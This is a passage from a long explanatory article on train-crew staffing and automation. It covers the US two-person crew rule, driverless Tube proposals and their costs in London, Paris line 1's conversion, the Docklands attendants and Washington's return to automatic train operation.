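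With so little evidence available, the regulator's position changed with the presidency. It proposed a two-person rule under Obama, withdrew the proposal under Trump and adopted a rule under Biden, and it interpreted the same six reports differently in 2019 and 2024. When it withdrew the proposal, it also tried to stop states from setting their own minimum crews, which led another appeals court to strike down the withdrawal in 2021. The Association of American Railroads, quoted in FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*, complained that the judges had rejected "robust data", although the regulator had just said that the data were inconclusive.

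### Safety and wages

Both sides had money at stake. SMART-TD, the largest rail union, whose members hold the jobs in question, joined the case to defend the rule. The railroads would save one worker's wages on every train with a one-person crew. They suggested in court that the rule was meant to please a political constituency, and more than 98.5% of some 13,500 public comments did support it. That count is better evidence of how well supporters organised than of how risky one-person crews are.

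The rule's terms help somewhat in judging whether it was meant to protect safety or jobs. If the regulator had wanted only to create work, it would not have let small railroads keep their one-person trains, including some with hazardous cargo. But anyone who wants to remove a conductor from a large railroad's trains must prove that the change would be "as safe or safer", which is hard because there is no good data. The railroads called this standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", and the Eleventh Circuit's majority answered that they had offered no support for this. A well-documented application from a large railroad would test that claim.

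The regulator estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork. It counted no wages, since large railroads already used two people. The railroads said that their largest cost was the savings they would now have to forgo. The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, thought that leaving out labour costs was reason enough to strike the rule down. But the rule made large railroads' trains safer only if some of those railroads would otherwise have cut their crews, and in that case it also cost them wages.

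Politicians and lobbyists were less careful than the judges. FreightWaves quoted Pete Buttigieg, then Transportation Secretary, as saying that "common sense tells us" very long trains should have two people aboard. The railroads' association called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary" the day it came out, according to *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews* (Lassen, 2024).

On 11 August 2026 the court upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority found that a safety regulator may act on informed judgement without waiting for crashes, and that this regulator had explained its decision well enough. It did not find that two people are safer than one. The National Taxpayers Union, which opposes the rule and considers one-person crews safe, acknowledged in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that the decision left the rule in force. A later administration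 could still repeal the rule, but its reasons would have to survive the same kind of review.

### New York's conductors

Most New York subway trains also have two people aboard, an operator at the front and a conductor near the middle who works the doors and makes announcements. Even the trains on the L and the 7, the two lines with ATO, carry conductors. In 2005 the transit authority began running some L trains with one person at quiet times. This evidently worked for the few months it lasted, but an arbitrator ruled that the authority had broken its contract with the Transport Workers Union.

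A contract can change at the next round of bargaining, so the union wanted a law. In June 2025 the state legislature passed a bill to require a conductor on most subway trains. Supporters said that a second employee protects passengers in an evacuation or a medical emergency, which is a fair point about a crowded ten-car train between stations. Opponents answered that most of the world's metros run trains with one crew member or none, and that the bill would keep today's staffing in law whatever equipment the city bought. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The conductors stayed because the veto did not change the union contract.

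### Freight trains with nobody aboard

While the firemen's dispute was still in the courts, a coal railway in Ohio was running trains with no crew. The Muskingum Electric Railroad, owned by a power company, opened in 1968, the same year as London's Victoria line. Its electric trains carried coal about 15 miles from a mine towards a power station, on a private line with no other traffic. The railway had signed none of the national agreements about firemen because it did not exist when the railroads made them. It closed in 2002, when the mine no longer needed it.

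Rio Tinto, a mining company, took on the harder task of automating a large working railway that already had drivers, in the remote Pilbara region of Western Australia. Its system, AutoHaul, made its first driverless delivery of iron ore in July 2018 and was in full operation by the end of that year. The network has about 1,700 kilometres of track. Controllers watch the trains from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, and the company installed cameras on the locomotives and at public road crossings.

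The savings went well beyond wages. A round trip from mine to port averaged about 800 kilometres and took about 40 hours, so each train needed several drivers in turn. The company had to house them in the desert and drive them out to meet their trains, and it expected AutoHaul to save about 1.5 million kilometres of road travel a year. Stopping to change drivers also delayed the ore. But AutoHaul cost about $940 million, far more than Rio Tinto first planned, and arrived years late.

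Few American railroads could make the trade that Rio Tinto made. Rio Tinto owns the mines, the track, the trains and the port terminals, so it could recover what it spent on one of them from another. American freight railroads run over one another's lines, share track with passenger trains and cross roads at about 200,000 places. When a train stops in the Pilbara, it blocks the company's own ore, but in an Ohio town it may block an ambulance. The conductor's remaining tasks are therefore more important in Ohio, and harder to hand to someone in a distant control room.

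The unions' position also differed, but this explains less than one might expect. Muskingum had no train crews to displace, while Rio Tinto automated its Pilbara trains even though it employed many drivers there. Those drivers had no equivalent of the 1937 agreement, and the high cost of employing them in the desert became the company's main reason to spend nearly a billion dollars on automation.

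## London's Victoria line and its drivers since 1968

London's Victoria line has kept an operator on every train since it opened in 1968, unlike the Muskingum coal railway, which opened the same year. Managers and politicians have since forecast several times that drivers would disappear from the Underground. Some critics blame the unions for the fact that drivers remain, while Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, cites the cost of rebuilding an old railway.

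### How the 1968 trains drove themselves

London Transport, which then ran the Underground, first tried the equipment in the early 1960s on a quiet stretch of the Central line near Hainault. In February 1968 John Morris, a transport minister, was asked in Parliament about trains that start, stop and change speed by computer. He said the Victoria line would be "the first fully automatic passenger service in the world" (Hansard, 1968). The trains would still have staff aboard.

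O'Flaherty, Jones and Glover (2019), engineers at the signalling company Siemens, explain in *Victoria Line* that two electronic units under passenger seats controlled each train. The rails carried coded electrical signals that indicated the speed limit. One unit, the safety box, picked up the code and compared the limit with the train's actual speed. The box held the brakes off while the train was below the limit, so they would come on if the train went too fast or lost the signal.

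The other unit, the autodriver, drove the train. Wire loops beside the track gave off tones of different frequencies, and the autodriver used the tones and the train's measured speed to control when it accelerated, coasted or braked. A faulty autodriver could spoil a stop, but the safety box would still brake a train that went too fast. Engineers could therefore modernise the autodriver without reassessing the train's safety, which made it far less work to change than the safety box. They replaced it twice while the original trains were in use.

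Even the timetable was automated. Machines along the line read it from a roll of punched plastic and set the routes for the trains.

That left the operator to work the doors, press the two start buttons and deal with anything that went wrong. Most Underground trains also had a guard, who rode at the rear in case the train came apart. The Victoria line ran without guards, so it needed one fewer worker on each train, but it kept the operator.

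### Earlier plans for trains without staff

Trains without crews ran under London decades before the Victoria line opened in 1968. *Automatic for the People*, a history of such schemes on the transport website London Reconnections, begins with the Post Office Railway of 1927, which had six and a half miles of double track and nine stations and carried mail rather than passengers.

In the early 1930s London Transport proposed running passenger trains with no staff aboard on the Aldwych branch, a short spur of the Piccadilly line. Two trains would leave opposite ends of the branch at the same moment, pass each other in the middle and repeat this all day. The scheme needed a new tunnel and a second train, and would have saved very little in wages. London Reconnections suspects that the real purpose was to find out what the Ministry of Transport would allow.

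The ministry rejected the plan in May 1935. Officials worried that no member of staff would be there to deal with an emergency, such as "the occurrence of … smoke". At the time, a driver in a tunnel could reach the line's controller only by clipping a telephone to wires that ran along the tunnel. Passengers on their own would probably have had no way to call for help, and staff might have learned of a fire only when the train failed to arrive.

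London Transport tried again in the early 1960s with a plan to extend the Aldwych branch to Waterloo and run it without staff. Parliament approved the extension, but the government would pay for either that or an extension of the Victoria line to Brixton, and it chose the Victoria line.

### Whether the early trains could run alone

In the Victoria line's early days, a train once left without its driver by accident. The driver had pressed the start buttons, but the train did not move, apparently because a set of doors had not closed properly. When the driver got out to check them, the train departed. Engineers urgently changed the electrical circuits. The incident showed that a train could set off by itself while someone still needed to check the doors.

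In ordinary service the trains still needed a driver's supervision because they did not always stop at the same point along the platform. London Transport had expected some overrunning and built long platforms to allow for it, but not long enough. Drivers quite often had to brake by hand to keep a train from passing its mark, and sometimes from continuing into the tunnel. According to London Reconnections, better electronics solved the problem only towards the end of the original trains' lives, about four decades later.

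Automatic driving was also slightly worse than manual driving at keeping a busy line moving. London Transport could not run more than 28.5 trains an hour on the Victoria line, although good drivers on a well-run manual line could manage 30. Slow acceleration and crude control equipment both contributed to the shortfall.

For the first few decades, stopping errors are enough to explain why the driver stayed, without reference to the unions. An unattended train would occasionally have stopped with its front doors facing a tunnel wall, with nobody aboard to correct it. This changed with new trains and signalling, which engineers finished installing in 2012. O'Flaherty and colleagues report that the line then ran 33 trains an hour at its busiest and has run 36 since 2017. The automatic system now drives well enough, and the operator is there for the remaining tasks.

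### Forecasts of driverless Tubes

In January 1980 London Transport ran a Central line train with no crew between Chigwell and Grange Hill, by way of Hainault. The Evening Standard ran the headline "Driverless Tubes in service by 1990" and expected almost the whole network to be fully automatic by 2010. The train carried no fare-paying passengers, so the trial did not test how an uncrewed train would cope with crowded doors or smoke, the problems a driver was there to handle.

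Similar forecasts returned in the 2010s. Boris Johnson, campaigning for re-election as mayor in 2012, promised driverless trains within a decade. That year Gareth Powell, London Underground's director of strategy, said it was "very unlikely" that the Underground would ever again buy trains with conventional drivers' cabs, according to BBC News' *TfL denies driverless Tube rain trial on London Underground* (2012). Yet Bull reports in *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* that Johnson had told fellow Conservatives in 2010 that he "would rather prioritise capacity" than pay for a new kind of train.

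### The business case of 2020

The pandemic emptied the Underground and left TfL dependent on government money. Johnson, by then prime minister, said in July 2020 that driverless trains should be a condition of the next bailout: "let's not be the prisoners of the unions any more". That August, TfL's analysts drew up a business case on driverless trains for a review of TfL's finances that the government had ordered from the accountants KPMG. Somebody leaked it to ASLEF, the train drivers' union, which published details in October, while TfL was negotiating for more money.

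The analysts put the capital cost of converting the whole network to GoA4, the grade for unattended trains, at over £7 billion. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* quotes their estimate that extra revenue and savings on running costs would reduce this to a net cost of £5.6 billion, a return of only about £1.4 billion. Most of that return would have to come from extra revenue, because the running-cost savings were just 5% of the upfront cost, or roughly £350 million. No line would cover its costs over the life of the equipment.

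Much of the money would go on platform edge doors, which open only when a train has stopped behind them. The analysts considered these essential, along with level boarding and devices that fill the gap between train and platform. But platform doors must line up with the train's doors, and several lines share platforms. Bull points out, for example, that District and Piccadilly trains have different doors but can use the same platform at Turnham Green. At Bank, the platforms curve so sharply that barriers would be very hard to fit. Trains might also spend longer at each station, because the gap fillers would have to slide out before the doors opened and retract after they closed.

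The tunnels were a bigger obstacle. *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, Hawkins's summary of the document, describes London's deep lines as small single-track tunnels without walkways, with long distances between some stations. If a train stops in one, passengers cannot step out onto a path beside it. Paris line 1, which went driverless earlier, has shallow tunnels that hold two tracks.

The analysts therefore assumed that an attendant would ride on every train to help passengers and deal with problems. The attendant would need fewer qualifications than a driver and earn less, but TfL would still need a similar number of people, so it would save only the difference between the two wages. The cost of maintaining the extra safety systems, cameras and fences would offset those savings. Owners of signal-control elevators had much the same problem.

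Conversion had a stronger business case when it was combined with new trains and signalling that a line needed anyway, and this option was rated "reasonable value for money". The Victoria line had a better case than the Piccadilly because it has a small fleet, few platforms and heavy demand throughout. The shallow lines, such as the District and the Metropolitan, had a very poor case. Even in the better cases, much of the benefit to passengers came from platform doors and level boarding, which TfL could install without removing drivers.

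TfL had a motive to reach an unfavourable answer because it was resisting the government's conditions at the time. In *The Debate*, a 2025 exchange in the newspaper City AM, Strickland dismisses TfL's analysis as "institutional bias" from managers who depend on good relations with the unions. Strickland works for the Taxpayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, and argues that London will eventually have to replace its old equipment anyway. That is a fair argument for combining automation with upgrades, and TfL's analysts accepted it, but widening a tunnel would still be an additional cost.

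### The government's condition and the decision of 2024

The government turned Johnson's demand into a requirement in stages. A £1.8 billion rescue package in November 2020 obliged TfL to review how it could switch to driverless trains. The settlement of June 2021 required progress towards converting at least one line, "subject to a viable business case". TfL and the Department for Transport had 12 months to prepare a full business case for the Waterloo & City line, which has only two stations, and 18 months to prepare one for the Piccadilly line.

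The settlement specified GoA3, so ministers were asking for trains with an attendant on board but no driver. These attendants could join a union and strike, as drivers do.

TfL's managers complied without enthusiasm. In October 2022 its outgoing commissioner, Andy Byford, told the London Assembly that converting to driverless trains would be "a folly" while some lines still lacked modern signalling. Talora also reports in *Tfl rules out driverless Tube trains* that Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, warned that the deep lines would need walkways and emergency access points, and so "an entire tunnel widening project". Managers in Paris had told TfL that they could not have justified the kind of conversion the government wanted for London.

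An April 2023 feasibility study found no insurmountable technical or operational barrier, according to *The Funding Challenges Preventing the Original Launch Dates* (CLondoner92, 2026), a blog that follows TfL's disclosures. But the study forecast that TfL would keep a member of staff on every train for the foreseeable future, and it described a decade-long transition timed to match new trains and signals.

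The work on driverless trains ended in late 2024. Mayor Sadiq Khan, answering a question from a Reform UK member of the London Assembly, wrote that driverless trains would cost "billions of pounds on each line" and that "it was agreed the work shouldn't be progressed any further" (reproduced in CLondoner92, 2024). Khan was not neutral, since he had called the idea "madness" years earlier. But by his account, the Department for Transport had led the work, for a government that wanted a driverless line. If so, the work's finding on cost is harder to dismiss as TfL's bias than the leaked document of 2020.

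### What the different totals cover

People who argue about driverless Tubes quote totals from £5.6 billion to £60 billion. Most of the gap comes from what they count.

| Figure | Lines | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over £7bn | Whole Underground | Extra capital cost of GoA4, on top of planned upgrades |
| £5.6bn | Whole Underground | The same, less savings and extra revenue |
| £4.4bn | Bakerloo | Conversion, apparently with new trains and signalling |
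| £10bn | Central | Conversion, apparently with new trains and signalling |
| £4.9bn | Piccadilly | Conversion, on top of trains already ordered |
| About £21bn | Bakerloo, Central, Waterloo & City | Not stated |
| £20bn–£60bn | Not stated | Not stated |

Finn Brennan, ASLEF's organiser on the Underground, said the £7 billion was on top of the money needed to upgrade existing lines, according to The Independent's *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground*. Khan gave the separate figures for the Bakerloo, Central and Piccadilly lines in an answer in December 2024. CyclingSid (2025) repeats them from the news site IanVisits in *The cost of driverless tube trains*, a post on a rail passengers' forum. The figures for these three lines add up to £19.3 billion, nearly three times the 2020 total for the whole network.

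The two sets of figures probably cover different costs. Khan's Piccadilly figure excludes trains TfL had already ordered, which implies that the Bakerloo and Central figures include new trains. Khan had also said that conversion made sense only alongside new trains, signalling and platform doors. The £7 billion is therefore closer to the cost of removing drivers from lines that London is upgrading anyway, while the larger figures are closer to what London must spend before a driverless train could run. Rising prices may also explain some of the difference.

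*What is GoA?* (CLondoner92, 2026) gives no source for its £21 billion figure, which does not fit with Khan's figures. Subtracting his figures for the Bakerloo and Central lines leaves £6.6 billion for the Waterloo & City line, which has four platforms and five trains. City AM mentioned a range of £20 billion to £60 billion when summing up Strickland's debate, but did not explain it.

### Drivers' pay against the cost of conversion

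A rough sum for the Piccadilly line shows how little drivers' wages could contribute. In the mid-2010s London Reconnections estimated that a driver cost London Underground at least £60,000 a year, including pension and national insurance, and that each train needed about four drivers to cover the week. For 100 trains:

100 trains × 4 drivers × £60,000 = £24 million a year

At that rate, it would take just over 200 years to save £4.9 billion, even if nobody replaced the drivers.

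Drivers' pay has risen a good deal since London Reconnections assumed a salary of about £46,000. Padgett, in *Tube drivers offered £80,000 new pay deal*, reports base pay of £71,170 and an offer, made after the strikes of September 2025, that would raise it to at least £77,692. If the full cost of a driver rose in proportion, the Piccadilly line's drivers would cost about £40 million a year, and the saving would still take about 120 years to cover the bill. Replacing each driver with an attendant on half the pay would double that time.

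This calculation understates the case for automation, because £4.9 billion would also buy more frequent trains and safer platforms. But the 2020 business case counted such benefits where they brought in revenue, included only the cost that conversion would add, and still found a large loss.

### The new Piccadilly trains

The Piccadilly line was supposed to get the first driverless Tube trains. Around 2010, TfL planned new trains and signalling for four deep lines, three of which might run without drivers. It ordered 94 Piccadilly trains from Siemens in 2018 but postponed the signalling because it could not pay for both. The first train was once due in 2022.

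In December 2025 TfL expected the Piccadilly line upgrade to cost more than the £2,994 million it had authorised, and the signalling still had no funding (*Piccadilly Line Upgrade Programme*, 2025). In May 2026 TfL said the first trains would enter service between December 2026 and June 2027. By late September Saville expected them by Christmas (*More pictures have been revealed of the Piccadilly line's new air-conditioned trains*, 2026).

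Drivers will operate the new Piccadilly line trains by hand, using the existing signals, so they will do more of the driving than a Victoria line operator did in 1968. TfL said in May that it had no plans for driverless trains on any line. Its analysis favoured converting a line when both the trains and the signals needed replacing, but on the Piccadilly line it is replacing only the trains.

### Whether the unions are the obstacle

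Grant Shapps, the Transport Secretary who attached the condition to TfL's bailouts, blames Khan for burying the plan. In LBC's *London held to ransom*, Shapps accuses the mayor of cowardice and striking drivers of protecting their privileges. Strickland writes of a "union veto", and the unions have threatened to use one. In 2012 the RMT, which represents drivers and many other Underground staff, promised to take "the action required to stop this", and in 2014 ASLEF vowed to "go to war".

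But no driverless plan has got far enough for the unions to have to carry out these threats. The narrow tunnels would be an obstacle even if drivers had no union. London has also failed to find money for improvements that would leave every driver in place, such as the Piccadilly line's signalling. In November 2026 the London Assembly was still asking for funding to replace the Bakerloo line's ageing trains (*Urgently replace Bakerloo line trains to prevent travel delays*, 2026). London has never had an equivalent of the American diesels, which already ran without a fireman's help.

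The Elizabeth line, which opened in 2022, is a useful comparison because its central tunnels are new. Byford said that the line had the features that driverless trains require, but that it has drivers because its trains continue onto the main line at both ends. Before it opened, London Reconnections had argued that removing drivers for the middle of the journey would only complicate the service. Cost and old tunnels therefore do not fully explain why London's trains have drivers, though this case can be explained without the unions.

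Removing drivers would not end strikes, though politicians promise this as the main benefit. Regulations require at least two trained staff in an underground station whenever it is open to the public, as CLondoner92 notes, so a walkout by station staff can close a line even if its trains can run without drivers. Station and depot staff led the strikes of September 2025, and the Docklands Light Railway, which has attendants instead of drivers, stopped as well.

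The unions' case is partly about money and partly about passengers. Brennan called driverless Tubes "a politically-driven fantasy". The leaked document supports ASLEF's view that converting the network would lose money, but it doesn't support calling the idea a fantasy, because TfL's analysts thought conversion could be reasonable value alongside an upgrade. ASLEF's general secretary, Mick Whelan, said that passengers always answer "a resounding 'No!'" when asked about driverless trains, according to Highways News' *Union says driverless tube would cost £7bn*. However, surveys may be a poor guide to what people will ride. London Reconnections observed that people who dislike the idea of a train without staff use elevators and airport shuttles without hesitation.

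The argument about emergencies is stronger. Christian Wolmar, a transport writer who opposed Strickland in the City AM debate, points out that a staff member may have to deal with as many as 1,000 panicking passengers in a narrow tunnel. Ministry officials raised much the same objection in 1935, as did TfL's analysts in 2020, and neither group had drivers' jobs to protect. The objection is a good reason to keep a trained person on the train, but a weaker reason to keep that person in a cab on a driver's pay. A future mayor with the money for platform doors and new signals would probably have to fight the unions over the cab and the pay.

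## Three other choices about metro drivers: Paris, Docklands and Washington

Paris removed the drivers from a metro line that had opened in 1900, and kept the line running during the change. The Docklands Light Railway in east London has never had drivers in cabs, but its trains have carried an attendant since 1987. Washington's trains ran automatically for more than 30 years, until a fatal collision in 2009 led managers to return all operators to manual driving.

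### Removing the drivers from Paris line 1

France already had driverless metros in 2004, when officials chose to convert line 1, then the busiest in Paris. Lille had opened one in 1983, and Paris had opened line 14 in 1998. The *Rail Modernization Program Plan* (2025) from Washington's transit authority, WMATA, calls line 14 the first high-capacity automated line in the world. Unlike those new lines, line 1 had existing drivers to displace and old platforms to rebuild.

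RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, automated line 1 in stages so that trains could keep running. It installed the platform doors first, mostly at night, while drivers were still running the old trains. Intelligent Transport's *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* lists adapting existing equipment to work with the doors as part of the project. Driverless trains then entered service in late 2011 and shared the track with driven trains for about a year, until the last drivers left the line at the end of 2012.

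RATP's claim that it had done all this without interrupting service was not quite true. CLEARSY's *Opening and closing Screen Doors Line 1 Paris* (2020) describes periods of up to several months when RATP briefly closed whole sections at times such as Sunday mornings and ran buses instead.

The new system had to be "better than the train driver in all fields", according to slides about the project published by ALAMYS (2012), an association of Latin American metros. Engineers therefore had to analyse every safety task the drivers performed. Elevator manufacturers had also replaced operators' tasks, but over decades and mostly one at a time.

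RATP also had to deal with strong unions, and it agreed that no driver would lose a job because of the conversion. Many drivers moved to other lines, and some became supervisors in the control centre. American railroads gave many firemen similar guarantees only after years of disputes and an act of Congress. RATP could make its promise because most of its other lines still needed drivers.

The usual figure for the cost of converting line 1 is about €600 million, including new trains. Hawkins cites a reported payback period of 15 years but doesn't say whether that counts extra fares as well as savings on wages. The line was fairly easy to convert because it has short distances between stations, mostly straight platforms, and shallow two-track tunnels, which London's deep lines lack.

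Line 4 was harder, according to RATP's chief executive, Jean Castex. Railway Gazette reports that RATP and the regional transport authority decided in 2013 to convert the 14-kilometre line and that the conversion cost €480 million. Work began in 2016 and finished in January 2024. Workers raised the platforms and fitted more than five kilometres of doors at 29 stations. RATP says it again avoided major closures. Some of the 52 trains came from line 14, according to International Railway Journal, so RATP did not have to buy a whole new driverless fleet.

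RATP has since hired Siemens to convert line 13. According to Metro Rail Today, Castex has also proposed automating lines 7 and 8, partly because their trains are old and RATP has trouble recruiting drivers. A shortage of drivers makes automation more attractive to managers and less threatening to current drivers.

Paris is strong evidence that a powerful union cannot always keep drivers on an old metro. It fits the conversion-cost explanation better, since line 1 had suitable tunnels and RATP renewed its trains and controls together. The conversion also let managers run trains during strikes, as British politicians had hoped driverless Tubes would. During the pension strikes of December 2019, lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the Paris metro stopped.

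### The attendants on the Docklands Light Railway

A Docklands train runs automatically and has no driver's cab, and passengers can sit at the front window. The attendant, called a passenger service agent, normally walks through the train, helps passengers, and checks and closes the doors at stations.

The attendant is also a trained driver. In *Things you only know if you're a DLR operator* (FitzGerald, 2019), Mike Warwicker, who had the job, says attendants drive the trains to and from the depot and whenever the automatic system breaks down. They use a small console at the front, which UKTram says is behind a locked panel.

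On 30 October 2007 a Docklands train left West India Quay with passengers but no attendant. It stopped normally at the next station, Westferry, where another attendant met it. The railway told Londonist (*Unmanned train*, 2007) that nobody had been in danger and that its control centre could take control of any train at any time. The run shows that the train could travel between two stations unattended in ordinary conditions, but not what would have happened if somebody had been caught in a door at the start.

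Something like that happened at Bank station in February 2017, when a train with an attendant aboard departed with a passenger's coat trapped in a door. She struggled out of the coat as the train dragged it away, and was distressed but not hurt. *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station*, an account by British accident investigators, explains that the trapped piece of coat was too small for the door's sensors to detect. From where he stood, the attendant could see that door only on a camera system, which was faulty.

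At peak times on the busier parts of the railway, attendants now work from the front panel. Hawkins says this is to manage the greater safety risks. In a packed train, an attendant among the passengers might not be able to reach a good place to check the platform, or get to the controls after a fault. But the front panel has no cab around it, so passengers can distract the attendant in a way they cannot distract a Tube driver.

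So crowding has made the attendant's job more like a driver's, although the trains still drive themselves. Because the Docklands railway began as a small light railway in the 1980s, it still holds "grandfather rights", which a newly converted line would not have, to run trains without drivers into open platforms, even at Bank. London's planners did not think they could do the same on the Tube, where the busiest stretches carry far more people.

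The Docklands attendant is there for residual tasks, like the attendant that TfL's analysts assumed for a driverless Tube.

### The collision that ended automatic driving in Washington

Washington opened its metro in 1976 with ATO. An operator in the cab worked the doors, made announcements and could switch to manual driving.

As on the Victoria line, the equipment that kept trains safe was separate from the equipment that drove them. The protection system used electrical circuits in the rails to detect each train and sent the trains behind it a maximum safe speed. It also supervised trains that operators drove by hand.

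An earlier accident had shown a weakness in relying on automatic driving in all conditions. In November 1995, managers told operators to use automatic mode at all times. During a blizzard in January 1996, a train did not receive an instruction to slow down and used its highest speed setting. That speed would have been safe on dry rails, but the rails were icy, and the train could not stop before hitting another train.

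The collision of 22 June 2009 near Fort Totten, on the Red Line, had a different cause. A train had stopped on a section of track where the circuit was faulty, and the protection system registered the section as empty. Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* quotes the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the system sent the train behind a command to run at 55 miles an hour and kept sending it until the trains collided. The operator applied the emergency brake too late. Nine people died, including the operator, and about 80 were injured.

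ATO had worked correctly, but its instructions were wrong because the track circuit had failed to detect a train. Investigators traced that failure to faulty equipment and poor maintenance. Washington nevertheless took ATO out of use on every line.

Manual driving did not repair the circuits, but an operator driving by hand might have been watching the track more closely and braked earlier, even with the same false speed command. That made manual driving a reasonable precaution while engineers looked for other bad circuits, but it explains the first months better than the next 15 years. Randy Clarke, who now runs the transit authority, said in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026) that the crash had "paralyzed" its plans for further automation for many years.

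Clarke's account supports a version of the trust explanation in which managers, rather than passengers, lose confidence. It also shows that an accident can make people distrust a part that did not fail.

### What changed when automatic driving returned

Apart from a Red Line trial that began in 2014, Washington's trains remained in manual operation until ATO returned to that line on 15 December 2024. The other lines followed in May and June 2025. Trains now also open their own doors, but the operator still looks along the platform from the cab window and closes them, as METRO Magazine describes.

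The change produced an unusually direct comparison between people and machines on the same railway:

| Measure | Manual driving | Automatic driving |
|---|---|---|
| Red Line, end to end | 70 minutes | 66 minutes, then 62 from late June 2025 |
| Trains passing a red signal, mid-December 2024 to early April 2025 | 3, on the other lines | 0, on the Red Line |
| Trains overrunning a station, 1 January to 29 October | 111 in 2024, mostly manual | 538 in 2025, mostly automatic |

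The first four minutes saved on the Red Line came with automatic driving. Sundaram (2025), in *Automatic Train Operations Update*, gives the later time as 62 minutes. The further saving is probably due partly to higher speed limits, which the authority was restoring at about the same time.

Red-signal overruns were less common under ATO, but the numbers are small. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) compares one line with all the others over less than four months, so the Red Line might well have had no overruns under manual driving either. There is still good reason to expect ATO to reduce overruns, because it follows the speed command and does not get distracted.

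Yet there were still 14 red-signal overruns across the system in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Seven of the 2025 overruns were in rail yards, according to *Red Signal Overrun Dulles Rail Yard* (2026), by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, the local regulator. Yards do not have automatic driving. But another 11 overruns followed in the first half of 2026, and at least six of these were outside the yards.

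One possible cause is the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, since operators still have to drive by hand in some of the harder conditions. The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours, automatic train operation* (2025) reports that trains do not use ATO in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, or when people are working on the line. But the totals do not separate manual from automatic driving, and there were so few incidents that the rise could be due to chance.

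Station overruns became more common. A train that overruns a station does not open its doors there, so passengers getting off have to travel on and come back. *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025), by the regulator WMSC, linked the increase to certain stations and types of train. At Judiciary Square, for example, trains of one type falsely detected the markers that tell them where to stop. Operators caused some overruns by pressing a button that cancelled the automatic stop, and the authority began disconnecting the button.

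The authority and the regulator disagreed about how much this mattered. The authority said that 99.97% of about 674,000 automatic stops on the Red Line had been correct, and that other metros did not count overruns as safety events. The regulator said in April 2025 that the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", quoted in WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). The regulator delayed the return of ATO to the Green Line by more than a month.

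Both had a point. Red Line overruns fell from 84 in the first month to 13 in the three weeks to early April. But even at 99.97% accuracy, about one stop in 3,000 went wrong, and each time an operator was there to deal with it. The Victoria line had a similar problem in its early decades. An unattended line needs either more accurate stops or a way for the control centre to correct a bad one.

### Washington's plan for unattended trains

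In April 2026 the authority's board endorsed a plan to convert the Red Line to GoA4, with platform doors and new signalling. The line's equipment is on average 43 years old, so the authority has to replace much of it whether or not the operators stay. It has budgeted $913 million over six years. By July, Global Mass Transit's *WMATA lays out USD1.6 billion plan to add platform doors and automation* (2026) put the plan's cost at $1.6 billion. If federal money arrives, trains could run without anyone in the cab in 2033 at the earliest.

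Saving on wages is a small part of the case for automation, as in London. The authority's 2025 plan estimated that new signalling alone would cost $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion and save up to $6 million a year in running costs. Full automation with doors at every station would cost about $1.8 billion and save up to $13 million a year. It would therefore cost at least $700 million more and save an extra $7 million a year, so the difference would take a century to repay.

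The authority still calculates that the full scheme would pay for itself in about 11 years, because it counts benefits to the region of up to $93 million a year, mostly the value of faster journeys and lives saved. The doors would presumably save most of those lives by keeping people off the tracks, and the authority could install them without removing the operators. But automation would make extra trains cheaper to run, since they would not need operators.

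In January 2026 the authority asked for a review by a panel of specialists from other metros, including those in Copenhagen, Honolulu, London and Madrid. According to WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026), the panel supported aiming for GoA4. It recommended estimating the cost of doors at all 27 stations and checking whether the existing trains were reliable enough. Madrid is converting its own busiest line, line 6, and expects to finish in 2027.

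Local 689 of the Amalgamated Transit Union, which represents Washington's operators, told WTOP that it did not oppose progress but considered removing operators "premature" (*Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*, 2026). An earlier version of the plan would have moved operators out of the cab and made them attendants, as on the Docklands railway. The authority could still choose that arrangement, but would lose much of the saving on staff.

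The regulator's findings give the union some support. WMSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) said that Washington's metro lacked a reliable radio system for operations and emergencies, and did not have enough rail traffic controllers. A train without staff would depend on both the radio system and the controllers.

### When a train stops between stations

The three systems differ most when something goes wrong:

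| | Paris lines 1, 4 and 14 | Docklands | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on board | None required | Attendant, usually among the passengers | Operator in the cab |
| Ordinary driving | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, except in some conditions |
| Doors | Automatic | Attendant checks and closes them | Open automatically; operator checks and closes them |
| Train stopped between stations | Control centre tries to restart it or sends staff | Attendant can drive it from the front panel | Operator can restart ATO or drive by hand |

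The operator's part in recovering from a fault can be simple. During a software test in Washington in November 2025, a train without passengers stopped unexpectedly as it approached McPherson Square. The operator pressed a button to restart ATO, and the train crept into the station at about five miles an hour. Control centre staff could restart ATO remotely if they had a working link to the train and knew that restarting was safe.

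Evacuation is harder to manage remotely. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, told McMurray that passengers on an unattended train would have to evacuate themselves, "a disaster in a system which runs on a third rail". The rail carries enough current to kill. Controllers can switch it off and speak to passengers over loudspeakers, but they cannot stop someone from forcing a door before the power is off. Clarke agrees that workers would still have to respond to emergencies, so the disagreement is about whether they need to be on the train already.

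Every metro line in Singapore can run automatically. After a series of breakdowns in 2025, a government taskforce proposed studying a way to bypass part of the signalling so that staff could drive a stalled train by hand to the next station at up to 18 kilometres an hour, according to Land Transport Guru. Passengers would then be less likely to have to walk along the track. Even a highly automated metro may therefore need people who can drive, though not necessarily one on every train.

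### Whether unattended lines are safer or more reliable

Comparisons between unattended and staffed lines generally favour the unattended ones, but the lines differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of removing the driver. The Washington authority, for example, says in its plan that punctuality in Paris rose from 79% to 98%, but does not specify the line or the period. When Line 1 became driverless, it also received new trains, signalling and platform doors, any of which could have reduced delays.
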